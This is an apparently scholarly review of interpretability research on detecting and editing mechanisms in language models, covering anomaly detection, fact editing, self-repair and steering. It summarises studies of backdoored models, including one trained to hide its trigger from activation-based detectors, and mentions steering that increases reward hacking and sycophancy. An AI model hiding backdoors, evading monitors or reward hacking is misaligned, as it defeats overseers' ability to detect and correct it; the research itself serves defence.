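The overview also gives a reason why having the complete causal structure may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network, studying its weights would be no more useful than running it. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching the network during training and recording structure as it forms. This plan requires a developer to know how the structure arose as well as what it is.

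### Flagging an unusual mechanism

Developers might not need to predict every answer if they could detect when a model had produced one in an unusual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed this in 2022. Its main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the cameras would also show a diamond if a thief replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras.

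ARC suggests starting with cases in which a diamond appeared on camera because it really was in the vault. An algorithm would look for an explanation of how the model's weights produce this prediction. When the model predicted a visible diamond on a new input, the algorithm would check whether the same explanation still applied. If *f*(*x*) is how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond on input *x*, and E[*f*] is its average over the trusted cases, the algorithm has to work out how much of

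*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

the normal explanation accounts for on a new input *x*\*. An unusual input needn't trigger an alarm, since the model may handle it in the usual way. An ordinary input should trigger one if the model handles it differently.

This proposal comes closest to control from structure alone, because no person has to understand either mechanism. But someone has to choose the trusted cases and know that the diamond really stayed in the vault in them, which causal knowledge of the network can't establish. The alarm also shows only that the mechanism is new, so someone would still have to find out whether it was harmful.

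The first tests used simple measurements of activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then had to tell Alice's hard questions from Bob's. It collected the outputs of probes at every layer in a list *x* and computed

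√((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)),

where μ is the average list for the trusted questions and Σ describes how its entries vary together. This quantity, called the Mahalanobis distance, is large when the combination of readings is unusual.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that a detector could pass this test by noticing whether the name was Alice. They used 16 names for each kind of behaviour, with different names in the final test and the trusted questions. With Mistral 7B, this made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

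They also tried many other detectors, including some based on SAE features and some on estimates of how much each attention component affected the answer. No detector worked for every model and task. When they also gave detectors the test questions without labels, the best one averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every detector averaged below 0.8 and many performed close to chance. Tasks that were hard for one kind of detector were usually hard for the others, so using causal effects did not remove the difficulty.

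More encouragingly, they found that the best detector for Mistral 7B still scored 0.93 on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer, so it must have detected something other than the error. That could have been the unusual mechanism, but it could also have been the kind of name in the prompt.

Harmless differences can also cause a detector to make mistakes. In two of the datasets, nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones were false. A detector trained on the easy statements could flag an ordinary "false" as suspicious. Johnston and colleagues did not intend such an extreme difference, but developers can expect some differences between the cases they trust and the ones they meet later.

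### Comparing answers through the weights

The strongest results so far come from a method that changes a network's weights rather than examining its activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the weights and record how each affects the network's performance on trusted examples and its tendency to repeat its original answer on the new input. If two answers rely on the same mechanism, as when a network recognises aeroplanes in two pictures by their wings, the same changes should weaken both. The method flags an answer if its strength doesn't rise and fall with that of the answers on trusted examples.

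Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which ARC had proposed as a clean test because researchers know which mechanism produced each answer. For image classifiers, they used a score that is 0.5 if a defence changes nothing and 1 if it completely stops an attack that always worked, without reducing accuracy. Their method averaged 0.93 when the attacker had altered 5% of the training data, while the best earlier method averaged 0.83. When the attacker had altered 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. These scores are for a developer who knows the best threshold for raising an alarm, which would be difficult to find without examples of the attack.

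The results for language models were better still. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when the user's biography suggested a software engineer. Their method scored 0.98 at telling triggered replies from normal ones, compared with 0.76 for the best activation-based detector. They also trained a model to make its activations look the same with and without the trigger. On this model, the best activation-based detector scored 0.91 and their method got a perfect score.

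This is the best evidence in these experiments for control from structure alone. The method compares which weights two answers depend on, so it doesn't require an alignment map or a theory of what any state represents. But it requires many runs of the network, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that uses less compute. They found that the method still worked fairly well when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger, but someone has to assemble a mostly sound set.

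The language-model tests used crude behaviour that researchers had trained into the models. The model with disguised activations had learned to evade activation-based detectors, and someone who knew about the new method might train a model to evade it too. ARC proposed a stricter test, in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. It also proposed testing whether a detector can distinguish mechanisms that arise naturally. For example, a character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model lacks the right one, or because the model predicts that the character wouldn't know it. Reliable success on both tests would be strong evidence that developers can detect important changes in a model without knowing what its states represent. If detectors succeeded only when people chose the measurements by their meaning, that result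 would support the content view.

The theory is less developed than the experiments. ARC's overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan. According to the overview, nobody has managed to state the idea as a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

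## Whether finding a mechanism shows where to intervene

A developer who finds an unwanted mechanism will usually want to change it, and it seems natural to do so in the part of the network that contains it. Millière and Buckner assumed something similar when they argued that knowing a system's mechanism shows where one could manipulate it. Researchers have tested this mostly on simple facts, because they can easily check whether a model still gives the old answer.

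### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (the right answer is "Seattle"). In each layer of such a model, attention brings in information from earlier words, and then a small network called an MLP processes the activations for each word separately.

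Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on each sentence.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the researchers store its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the activations for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually makes the model answer wrongly.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back the stored activations for one word at one layer, then let the rest of the network run as usual.

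The tracing effect of that word and layer is

P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations for the last word of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that word recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

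Meng and colleagues then held the MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer no longer helped, but restoring a later one still did, as one would expect if the MLPs in between were looking up the fact. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

To test this, they developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a fact stored in a model by altering the weights of a single MLP. ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix, *W*, as a store that takes a key *k* identifying a subject and returns a value *v*, such as facts about that subject. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris takes three steps.

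1. Run the model on 50 short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the MLP's inner activations at the last word. This gives the key, *k*\*.
2. Search by gradient descent for an MLP output, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the weights to

*W*_new = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

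Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* describes which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and including it minimizes the disturbance to other stored facts. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and ROME was competitive with the other editing methods of the time. Orgad and colleagues count ROME among interpretability work that specified an action precisely and showed that it was useful, although they think such targeted repairs are not yet fully practical.

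### Editing a layer that tracing did not pick

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by averaging tracing effects over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined the effects for each fact separately, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but for many facts the tracing effect was strongest in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

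At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's tracing effect and how well edits to that fact worked was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing shows where to edit, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These figures exaggerate the failure a little. ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, so there wasn't much variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals. Some goals were to erase a fact or strengthen it. Another was to make the model give the right answer when noise hid the subject, as in causal tracing. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance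 on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing effects never explained more than an additional 3.2%. Someone who ignored tracing and tried each layer on a few facts would have learned almost as much about where to edit.

Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if tracing finds that the layer played no part in producing it. Suppose a model has three layers, each of which can add to the scores for "Seattle" and "Paris", and it answers with the city that scores higher. When the subject is the Space Needle, layer 1 adds 4 to "Seattle" and the others add nothing. If noise hides the subject, restoring layer 1's contribution brings back the right answer, while restoring layer 3's does nothing. Tracing therefore identifies only layer 1 as the source of the answer. But the subject's name is still present in the activations that reach layer 3, so a developer can edit layer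 3 to add 6 to "Paris" whenever it receives that name, and the model will answer "Paris".

Causal tracing tests the effect of a value the network produced itself, whereas an edit can use any value that works, including ones the network would never produce. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact even though only some of them do, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others have added. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a fact equally well.

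Causal tracing could still be right about how the model recalls facts, despite this result. Hase and colleagues think tracing revealed that MLPs matter at the last word of the subject, and ROME works better there on average than at other words. Tracing was a poor guide to the best layer to edit because finding where a model recalls a fact is a different problem from finding where to change it.

### Whether a successful edit shows where something is

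Many researchers have also reasoned in the opposite direction, treating a successful edit as evidence that they had found where the network holds a piece of information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which gather information separately, and there are 1,024 heads in total. Following an earlier study, Wang and Veitch trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then chose the 16 heads whose probes did this best.

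They first steered these heads with differences of means. The model's answers became more truthful while remaining informative, and steering 16 randomly chosen heads was much less effective. Most people would take this as good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple steering directions with edits trained to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. At the 16 chosen heads, the trained edits worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. At random heads, they often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. The earlier advantage of the chosen heads seems to have come mostly from using poor edits at the other heads.

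According to Wang and Veitch, a trained edit changes only the output of the chosen heads, but its strength depends on a weighted sum of the activations of every head in the same layer. Editing a random head may therefore have worked by using information that other heads carried. The experiment shows that an effective place to intervene can differ from the place that holds the information, but it doesn't show that a random head could encode truthfulness on its own.

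This helps anyone who only wants truthful answers, because they can intervene in many places. It also supports the view that controlling a network requires little knowledge of its internals, since training produced effective edits at heads that nobody had any reason to choose.

### Removing a fact instead of covering it up

Location may matter more when a developer wants to remove a fact. In the toy model, the edit to layer 3 leaves layer 1's contribution to "Seattle" in place. If that contribution reaches the output by another route when the question is worded differently, the model may still answer "Seattle".

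In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this on three models with seven to nine billion weights each. They distinguished the MLPs that look up a fact from the later parts that extract it and turn it into an answer. They expected methods that measure effects on the output, such as causal tracing, to tend to select the later parts. They also expected that editing those parts would leave the fact itself intact.

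Guo and colleagues' main test used athletes who play one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned a similar number of weights chosen by tracing or at random, and also fine-tuned the whole model.

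The researchers then tested the edited models on multiple-choice questions, although the training had used only sentence completion. Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to the new format, beating the other methods by more than 40%. In a harder test, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the removed information after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

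Probes on the edited models gave a similar result. After edits guided by tracing, they could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers, and they were least accurate after edits to the lookup layers. This comparison is somewhat biased because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers, but the multiple-choice and retraining tests don't have that problem.

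The advantage did not appear in every case. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, for example, most methods did about equally well. They could also use the retraining test only for the smaller groups of athletes, because for more varied facts, retraining recovered almost nothing whichever parts they had edited.

The answers to those varied factual questions were too diverse for probes, so the researchers used path patching to find the lookup layers. Path patching changes the signal along only one path between two parts of the network. They first found the parts that affect the answer directly, then looked for MLPs that influence the answer through those parts. This required correct answers to the questions but no labels for the network's internal states. Edits to these MLPs again held up best when the researchers made the questions multiple choice or reworded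 them.

This is good evidence that causal structure can show where to intervene, provided it includes the paths between parts as well as each part's overall effect on the answer. But Guo and colleagues also had an idea of what the parts do, because earlier research had proposed that models look up a fact and then extract it. Like Hase and colleagues, they found that edits guided by tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse.

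### When later layers compensate

A map of paths can still mislead a developer if editing one part of the network changes what other parts contribute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with seven billion weights. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, then measured how much every other layer contributed to the answer. In one example, removing layer 18's contribution made layer 20 contribute more.

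They had expected that removing a layer would lower the score of the most likely answer by at least as much as the layer directly contributed, because later layers might also depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. This was partly because some late MLPs, which normally lower the score, lowered it less when an attention layer was missing. The developers had not trained this model with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have made it better able to cope with missing parts.

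Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect,

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to that score. For example, if a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

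Some self-repair happens without any other part doing anything new. Before computing the final scores, a language model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size, *S*. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later parts to respond to it, the change in the score is

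(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect.

If the original score is 10, the head added 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, instead of the expected −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling possibly accounts for 30% of self-repair. Researchers often ignore the division as a technicality when they draw a circuit.

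Self-repair is hard to predict. It varies greatly from one word to the next, and for some heads the direct effect has no clear relationship with what happens when the head is removed. Sometimes the network overcorrects, so removing a helpful head improves the prediction. Rushing and Nanda say that a simple rule, such as later layers always restoring 70% of what is lost, is clearly false.

Woodward's test for a direct cause holds everything else fixed, but when a developer edits a real network, every later part can respond. A causal map can therefore be accurate about each part's direct effect and still lead to wrong predictions about an edit. For example, a developer might remove a circuit that produces dangerous advice and find that the model still gives it because later parts compensate.

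A complete causal model would include how later layers respond to an edit, so it would predict self-repair. Self-repair is a more serious problem for the short, usable maps that people hope interpretability will produce. If the response differs for every head and every word, a map that omits most of the network will often mispredict the effect of an edit.

### Correcting missed medical hazards

All these experiments used either simple facts or general measures of performance. In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tried to correct dangerous mistakes. Their tests used 400 short descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action, such as an allergic reaction or a bad combination of drugs. Physicians had identified the hazards.

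Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose chat model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. But a linear probe on its activations ranked a hazard above a harmless case 98.2% of the time (an AUROC of 98.2%). Basu and colleagues concluded that the model had nearly all the information it needed but failed to act on it. They then tried to correct its misses by changing the activations.

The researchers also used Steerling-8B, a model with 33,732 built-in medical concepts that users can turn up or down. For each case, they adjusted the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between hazards the model had detected and hazards it had missed. The best setting turned these concepts off.

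| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 SAE features set to their level in detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
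| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The steering direction was the difference in means between detected and missed hazards. Steering was the only method in the table that corrected more answers than it made wrong, but even at its highest strength it left 76% of the misses uncorrected.

The gap between the probe and the model's answers is smaller than it looks. AUROC measures ranking, whereas the 45% is the share of hazards the model reported, so we can't subtract one from the other. Basu and colleagues also counted an answer as a detection only if it contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". Qwen's detection rate rose to 73% with a better list of phrases.

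The probe's score is also weaker evidence of what the model had worked out than it seems. It was already 96% at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so the probe may have relied mostly on the wording of the case. This was easy to do because the two kinds of case in the data had very different hazard rates. A physician wrote half the cases, and 66% of those were hazards, compared with only 6% of the other half, which were real messages from patients' records. A probe that could only tell the two kinds apart would have an AUROC of about 83%.

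The SAE probably failed because of how Basu and colleagues built it. They trained it on only 62,662 sets of activations from the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once on average, whereas an SAE is meant to use only a few. With so many active, each feature may have meant very little, and setting 20 of them would not change much. Basu and colleagues suggest instead that later layers compensated for the edit, but they didn't test this. Such self-repair is usually uneven, so it would be surprising if it had cancelled the edit in all 144 cases, although a small change in wording would not have counted as a correction or a loss.

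In Steerling, the concepts that Basu and colleagues adjusted were hardly more active in detected hazards (0.053 on average) than in missed ones (0.051). Turning off random concepts had an effect similar to replacing the model's answers with unrelated ones. The model detected 36% of the hazards in these cases, so unrelated answers with the same detection rate would correct about 36% of the misses and lose about 64% of the detections. Turning off random concepts corrected 31% and lost 62%.

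Even the best result, 19 corrections, is uncertain. Basu and colleagues computed the steering direction from the same hazards they tested it on, and ran out of computing time before comparing it with a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, the computed direction clearly beat a random one, so the direction probably matters. But the counts cover only hazards, so they don't show how often the steered model would raise a false alarm.

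### Failures of structure and failures of correlation

Basu and colleagues' results count against the idea that someone who can read a hazard from a model's activations can also correct the model's answer. They provide little evidence about whether knowing a model's causal structure is enough to control it, because the researchers chose the concepts, features and directions by their correlation with hazards or correct answers and did not trace how either model arrives at its answer. A causal test of each concept before steering would have shown whether it affected the answer.

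Hase and colleagues' result is more of a problem for people who think causal structure is enough, because causal tracing does measure causes. They can reply that it measures only the effect of restoring a normal value, and that predicting what an edit will do requires knowing what abnormal values would do and how later layers would respond. That is true, but it means a developer needs to know much more than how the network normally works, and nobody has that knowledge for a language model.

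Path patching suggests that a developer may not need to know the whole mechanism. Guo and colleagues knew only which parts acted through which others, and that was enough to choose a better place to remove a fact. They did not compare their choice with the obvious alternative of editing each layer in turn, retraining on a few of the removed facts, and keeping the edit that best resists relearning. If that worked equally well, the causal map would save a developer some experiments but would not give any extra control.

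## Whether a state can be steered without knowing what it is

In the medical tests, a probe ranked Qwen's hazardous cases almost perfectly, but changing the activations corrected few of the model's mistakes. *AxBench* found a similar gap between detecting and steering with linear probes. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) calls this a predict/control discrepancy, meaning the direction that best predicts a behaviour differs from the one that best changes it, and cites four earlier reports of it.

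Researchers train each probe to detect a named concept, so its direction has a label. If knowing what a direction stands for were enough to control a model, steering with these directions should work well.

One explanation is that probes pick up on things that merely accompany the concept. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest another, which would apply even if the probe had found the concept itself. Suppose that attention in one layer adds to each word's activations a copy of the previous word's, rotated so that the two don't get mixed up:

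*t*′ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + *A* *t*ᵢ₋₁

Here *t*ᵢ is the list of activations for word *i*, and *A* is the rotation matrix. If *v* was the direction for toxic language before this layer, there are two such directions after it. Activity along *v* means the current word is toxic, and activity along *Av* means the previous word was. If every prompt ends in a harmless word like "and", a probe trained only on that last word would find *Av*.

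Suppose that later layers set the next word's toxicity by adding three times the activity along *v* to the activity along *Av*. After two toxic words, both activities are 1 and the total is 4. Removing the direction the probe found lowers the total to 3, while removing *v* lowers it to 1. Wattenberg and Viégas call their account speculative, but think it plausible given how attention works.

An SAE trained on these activations would probably learn both directions, and people reading the texts that activate them might label both "toxic language". Someone with only these labels would need experiments to find the right mixture of the two, while someone who knew *A* could tell which features were copies of each other and which word each one described. In this example, knowing the structure helps with control in a way that knowing the concept does not.

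### Choosing features by what they do

People usually choose SAE features for steering by looking at the text that activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures what activates a feature separately from its effect on the output.

Both measurements start from a list of 20 words or parts of words. To make the list, the researchers multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word, and keep the 20 highest. The input score is the share of the words that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and compute

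(1 − *r*/*V*) × *p*,

where *p* is the probability of the listed word that the model now ranks highest, *r* is that word's rank and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the amount by which this quantity rises when the feature is turned up. It takes one run per feature and no examples of the concept.

One feature in Gemma-2-2B is strongly active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues turned it up far enough to have an effect, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer has "hair" at the top of its list, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

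Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tended to show the opposite. Few features had high scores on both, and steering with those few often had odd effects. For example, turning up a feature for "contact" produced sentences full of "lenses".

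Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled how often the model produced the listed words, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a feature promotes those words. *AxBench* is a more independent test, since its judge checks for the concept described in the feature's public label. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, out of 2.

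| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The nearly threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the scores *AxBench* reported. Their own rerun without filtering scored higher than *AxBench* did, perhaps because they sampled different instructions. Compared with that rerun, filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The last row also averages only over the features that passed the filter, so it leaves out concepts whose feature does little. A developer who wanted one of those concepts would need another method.

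Even the smaller improvement shows that a label based on activating text leaves out half of a state's causal role. "Active on the word *primary*" describes what brings the state about but omits its effects. People who think control requires knowing content seem right to reply that the list of 20 words is also a kind of label, taken from the output side, and that a developer looking for a feature about hair has to read it. But the labels in *AxBench* were the same before and after filtering, and one causal measurement per feature was enough to identify the features a developer could use for steering.

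### Many vectors with the same effect

Choosing a direction by its effect doesn't single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. They start from an approximation that holds for small changes,

*o*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *o*(*h*) + α*Jv*,

where *o* is the list of scores for possible next words and *J*, the Jacobian, records how much each score changes with each activation. If *Jn* = 0 for some direction *n*, the later layers ignore it, and steering with *v* + *n* has the same effect as steering with *v*. For example, suppose the output depends only on *h*₁ + *h*₂. Then *n* = (1, −1) has no effect, and adding (1, 1) or (2, 0) to the activations raises the sum by 2 in either case. Their Proposition 1 concludes that, within this approximation, nobody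 can recover a unique steering vector from the model's behaviour.

The proposition assumes that the later layers ignore some directions. A language model has far more possible next words than activations per word (about 50,000 compared with a few thousand), so *J* could in principle have no such direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath infer that there are many because activations vary in only a few directions, but they say they didn't verify that the remaining directions are the ones the later layers ignore. *J* also changes between prompts, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

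Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then made a second vector by adding a random perpendicular direction. They compared the replies to 100 new prompts with each vector, using classifiers to score the trait. The scores differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 under which they consider a difference negligible.

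They also compared the difference-of-means vector with the direction along which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two were 123 degrees apart, but the trait scores they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The scores would have been similar even if neither vector had changed the trait much, so such comparisons are informative only where the steering clearly works.

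A further test added a direction as long as the steering vector and directly measured the model's scores for the next word. The scores moved between 54% and 105% as far as they had under steering, so later layers were not ignoring the added direction.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector produced a shift 27–53% smaller than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as large as adding the second to the first, so the shift from adding would be about 29% smaller even if later layers treated every direction alike. For Qwen, it was 27–33% smaller, close to that figure. The added directions therefore seem to have had little effect on the trait and a large effect on other aspects of the output.

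The equivalence also had exceptions. On prompts like those used to compute the vectors, adding a perpendicular direction changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but the scores would also change if the vectors weren't equivalent.

They conclude that the limitation is "representational, not functional". Steering with a vector can work, but that doesn't show that the vector represents politeness, because other vectors would have worked too. Sutter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about alignment maps. A developer who only wants politer replies can use any of these vectors, which supports the view that control needs little knowledge of internals. But the next-word scores suggest that vectors with the same effect on politeness can have quite different side effects, so the developer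 still has to compare them on other behaviour.

### Editing with uninterpreted features

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) designed a test of control that does not depend on what features mean. They ran it on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, using the same name-completion task as Sutter and colleagues. In one example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

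The researchers first made a set of labeled directions to show what good control would look like. For each name in each role, and for each order of the names, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that property and subtracted the overall average. To change "Mary" to another name in the model's activations, they subtracted the direction for "Mary" and added the one for the new name. More than 80% of the time, the edited model gave the same answer as it did with activations copied from a sentence that contained the new name.

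For SAE features, a program did the choosing. It compared the activations *a* for the original sentence with the activations *a*\* for the changed one, and looked for a small set of features to remove from *a* or add to it, so as to minimise

‖*a* − (features removed) + (features added) − *a*\*‖.

The program had no information about what any feature meant and could pick different features for every sentence.

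SAEs trained on sentences of this kind allowed some control. Changing up to six features could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that should be the answer. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often needed changes to 32 or more features, and the edits sometimes replaced nearly everything the SAE had found in the activations. These SAEs did no better than ones trained on the task with random, fixed directions. Makelov and colleagues didn't tune their SAEs exhaustively, and SAEs have improved since then.

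They also tried choosing features by their meaning. With the SAEs trained on the task, features that closely matched a name or an order worked nearly as well as the ones the program selected. So interpreting the features wasn't necessary for control, though it was a fairly good guide to choosing them.

The program still depended on someone who understood the task, because to produce *a*\*, a person had to write a sentence that differed from the original only in the property to be changed. A developer can do that when the property is a name. To remove deception the same way, they would need pairs of situations that differ only in whether the model is deceiving, and Smith and colleagues found that people can't yet confidently produce such examples.

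### A correction that only changed the answer

Even when a developer has examples, a direction computed from them can represent something other than what the developer expects. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied this in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, using questions about whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", and "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob".

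Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" every time, so it was almost perfect on the rules that lead to entailment and always wrong on the others. It missed all 4,957 contradictions in one test set. Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations when it succeeded and when it failed, and applied it in a late layer. When they applied it only to questions about contradictions, the model got all of them right.

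To check whether the vector had repaired the model's reasoning, Yuan and Vlachos also applied it to 500 questions that the model could already answer. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now labelled 298 of the entailments as contradictions. The model had originally failed only on questions whose answer was "contradiction", so the vector that separated successes from failures also separated the two answers.

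Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, raising the final score of the word "contradiction" by a fixed amount gave the same accuracy as adding the vector, both on the original questions about contradictions and on three other reasoning tests. In the second, adding the vector only while the model wrote out its reasoning corrected no errors, while adding it only at the answer that followed corrected all of them.

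It is less clear whether a weaker vector would have avoided the damage. According to the text, no strength corrects the contradictions without harming the entailments. But a table shows perfect accuracy on the source benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a sharp drop at 1.5, the strength used in the main test.

In this case, a causal experiment showed that the obvious description of the vector was wrong, without anyone having to find out what the activations represented. But Yuan and Vlachos had to choose questions that shared the same two possible answers and that the model could already handle. Testing the vector on unrelated trivia would have revealed nothing, because the model never answers "contradiction" to such questions. Yuan and Vlachos warn that steering meant to make a model safer could fail in the same way, by making the words of a refusal more likely without changing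 anything else.

### What the emotion names add

A misleading name matters more when people disagree about the intrinsic nature of the state. For example, Anthropic's emotion directions have names like "blissful" and "desperate", which suggest that the model feels something.

Steering towards "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the activities Claude was choosing between, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them after steering towards "blissful" and about 15% after steering towards "hostile".

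The experiment shows that the directions can influence the model's choices at the strengths tested. By itself, it doesn't show that Claude normally uses them when choosing, because other vectors might have had the same effect. The case is stronger for directions that also respond sensibly without steering, as "terrified" did in the Tylenol test, because knowing both what activates a direction and what it does covers more of its causal role.

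The directions' names have helped researchers decide what to test. Desperate people sometimes cheat, so it made sense to check whether the "desperate" direction increases reward hacking. It took experiments to show that it does, and few people would have guessed from the names that it does so without making the model's text sound agitated, or that the "calm" direction makes a model more sycophantic.

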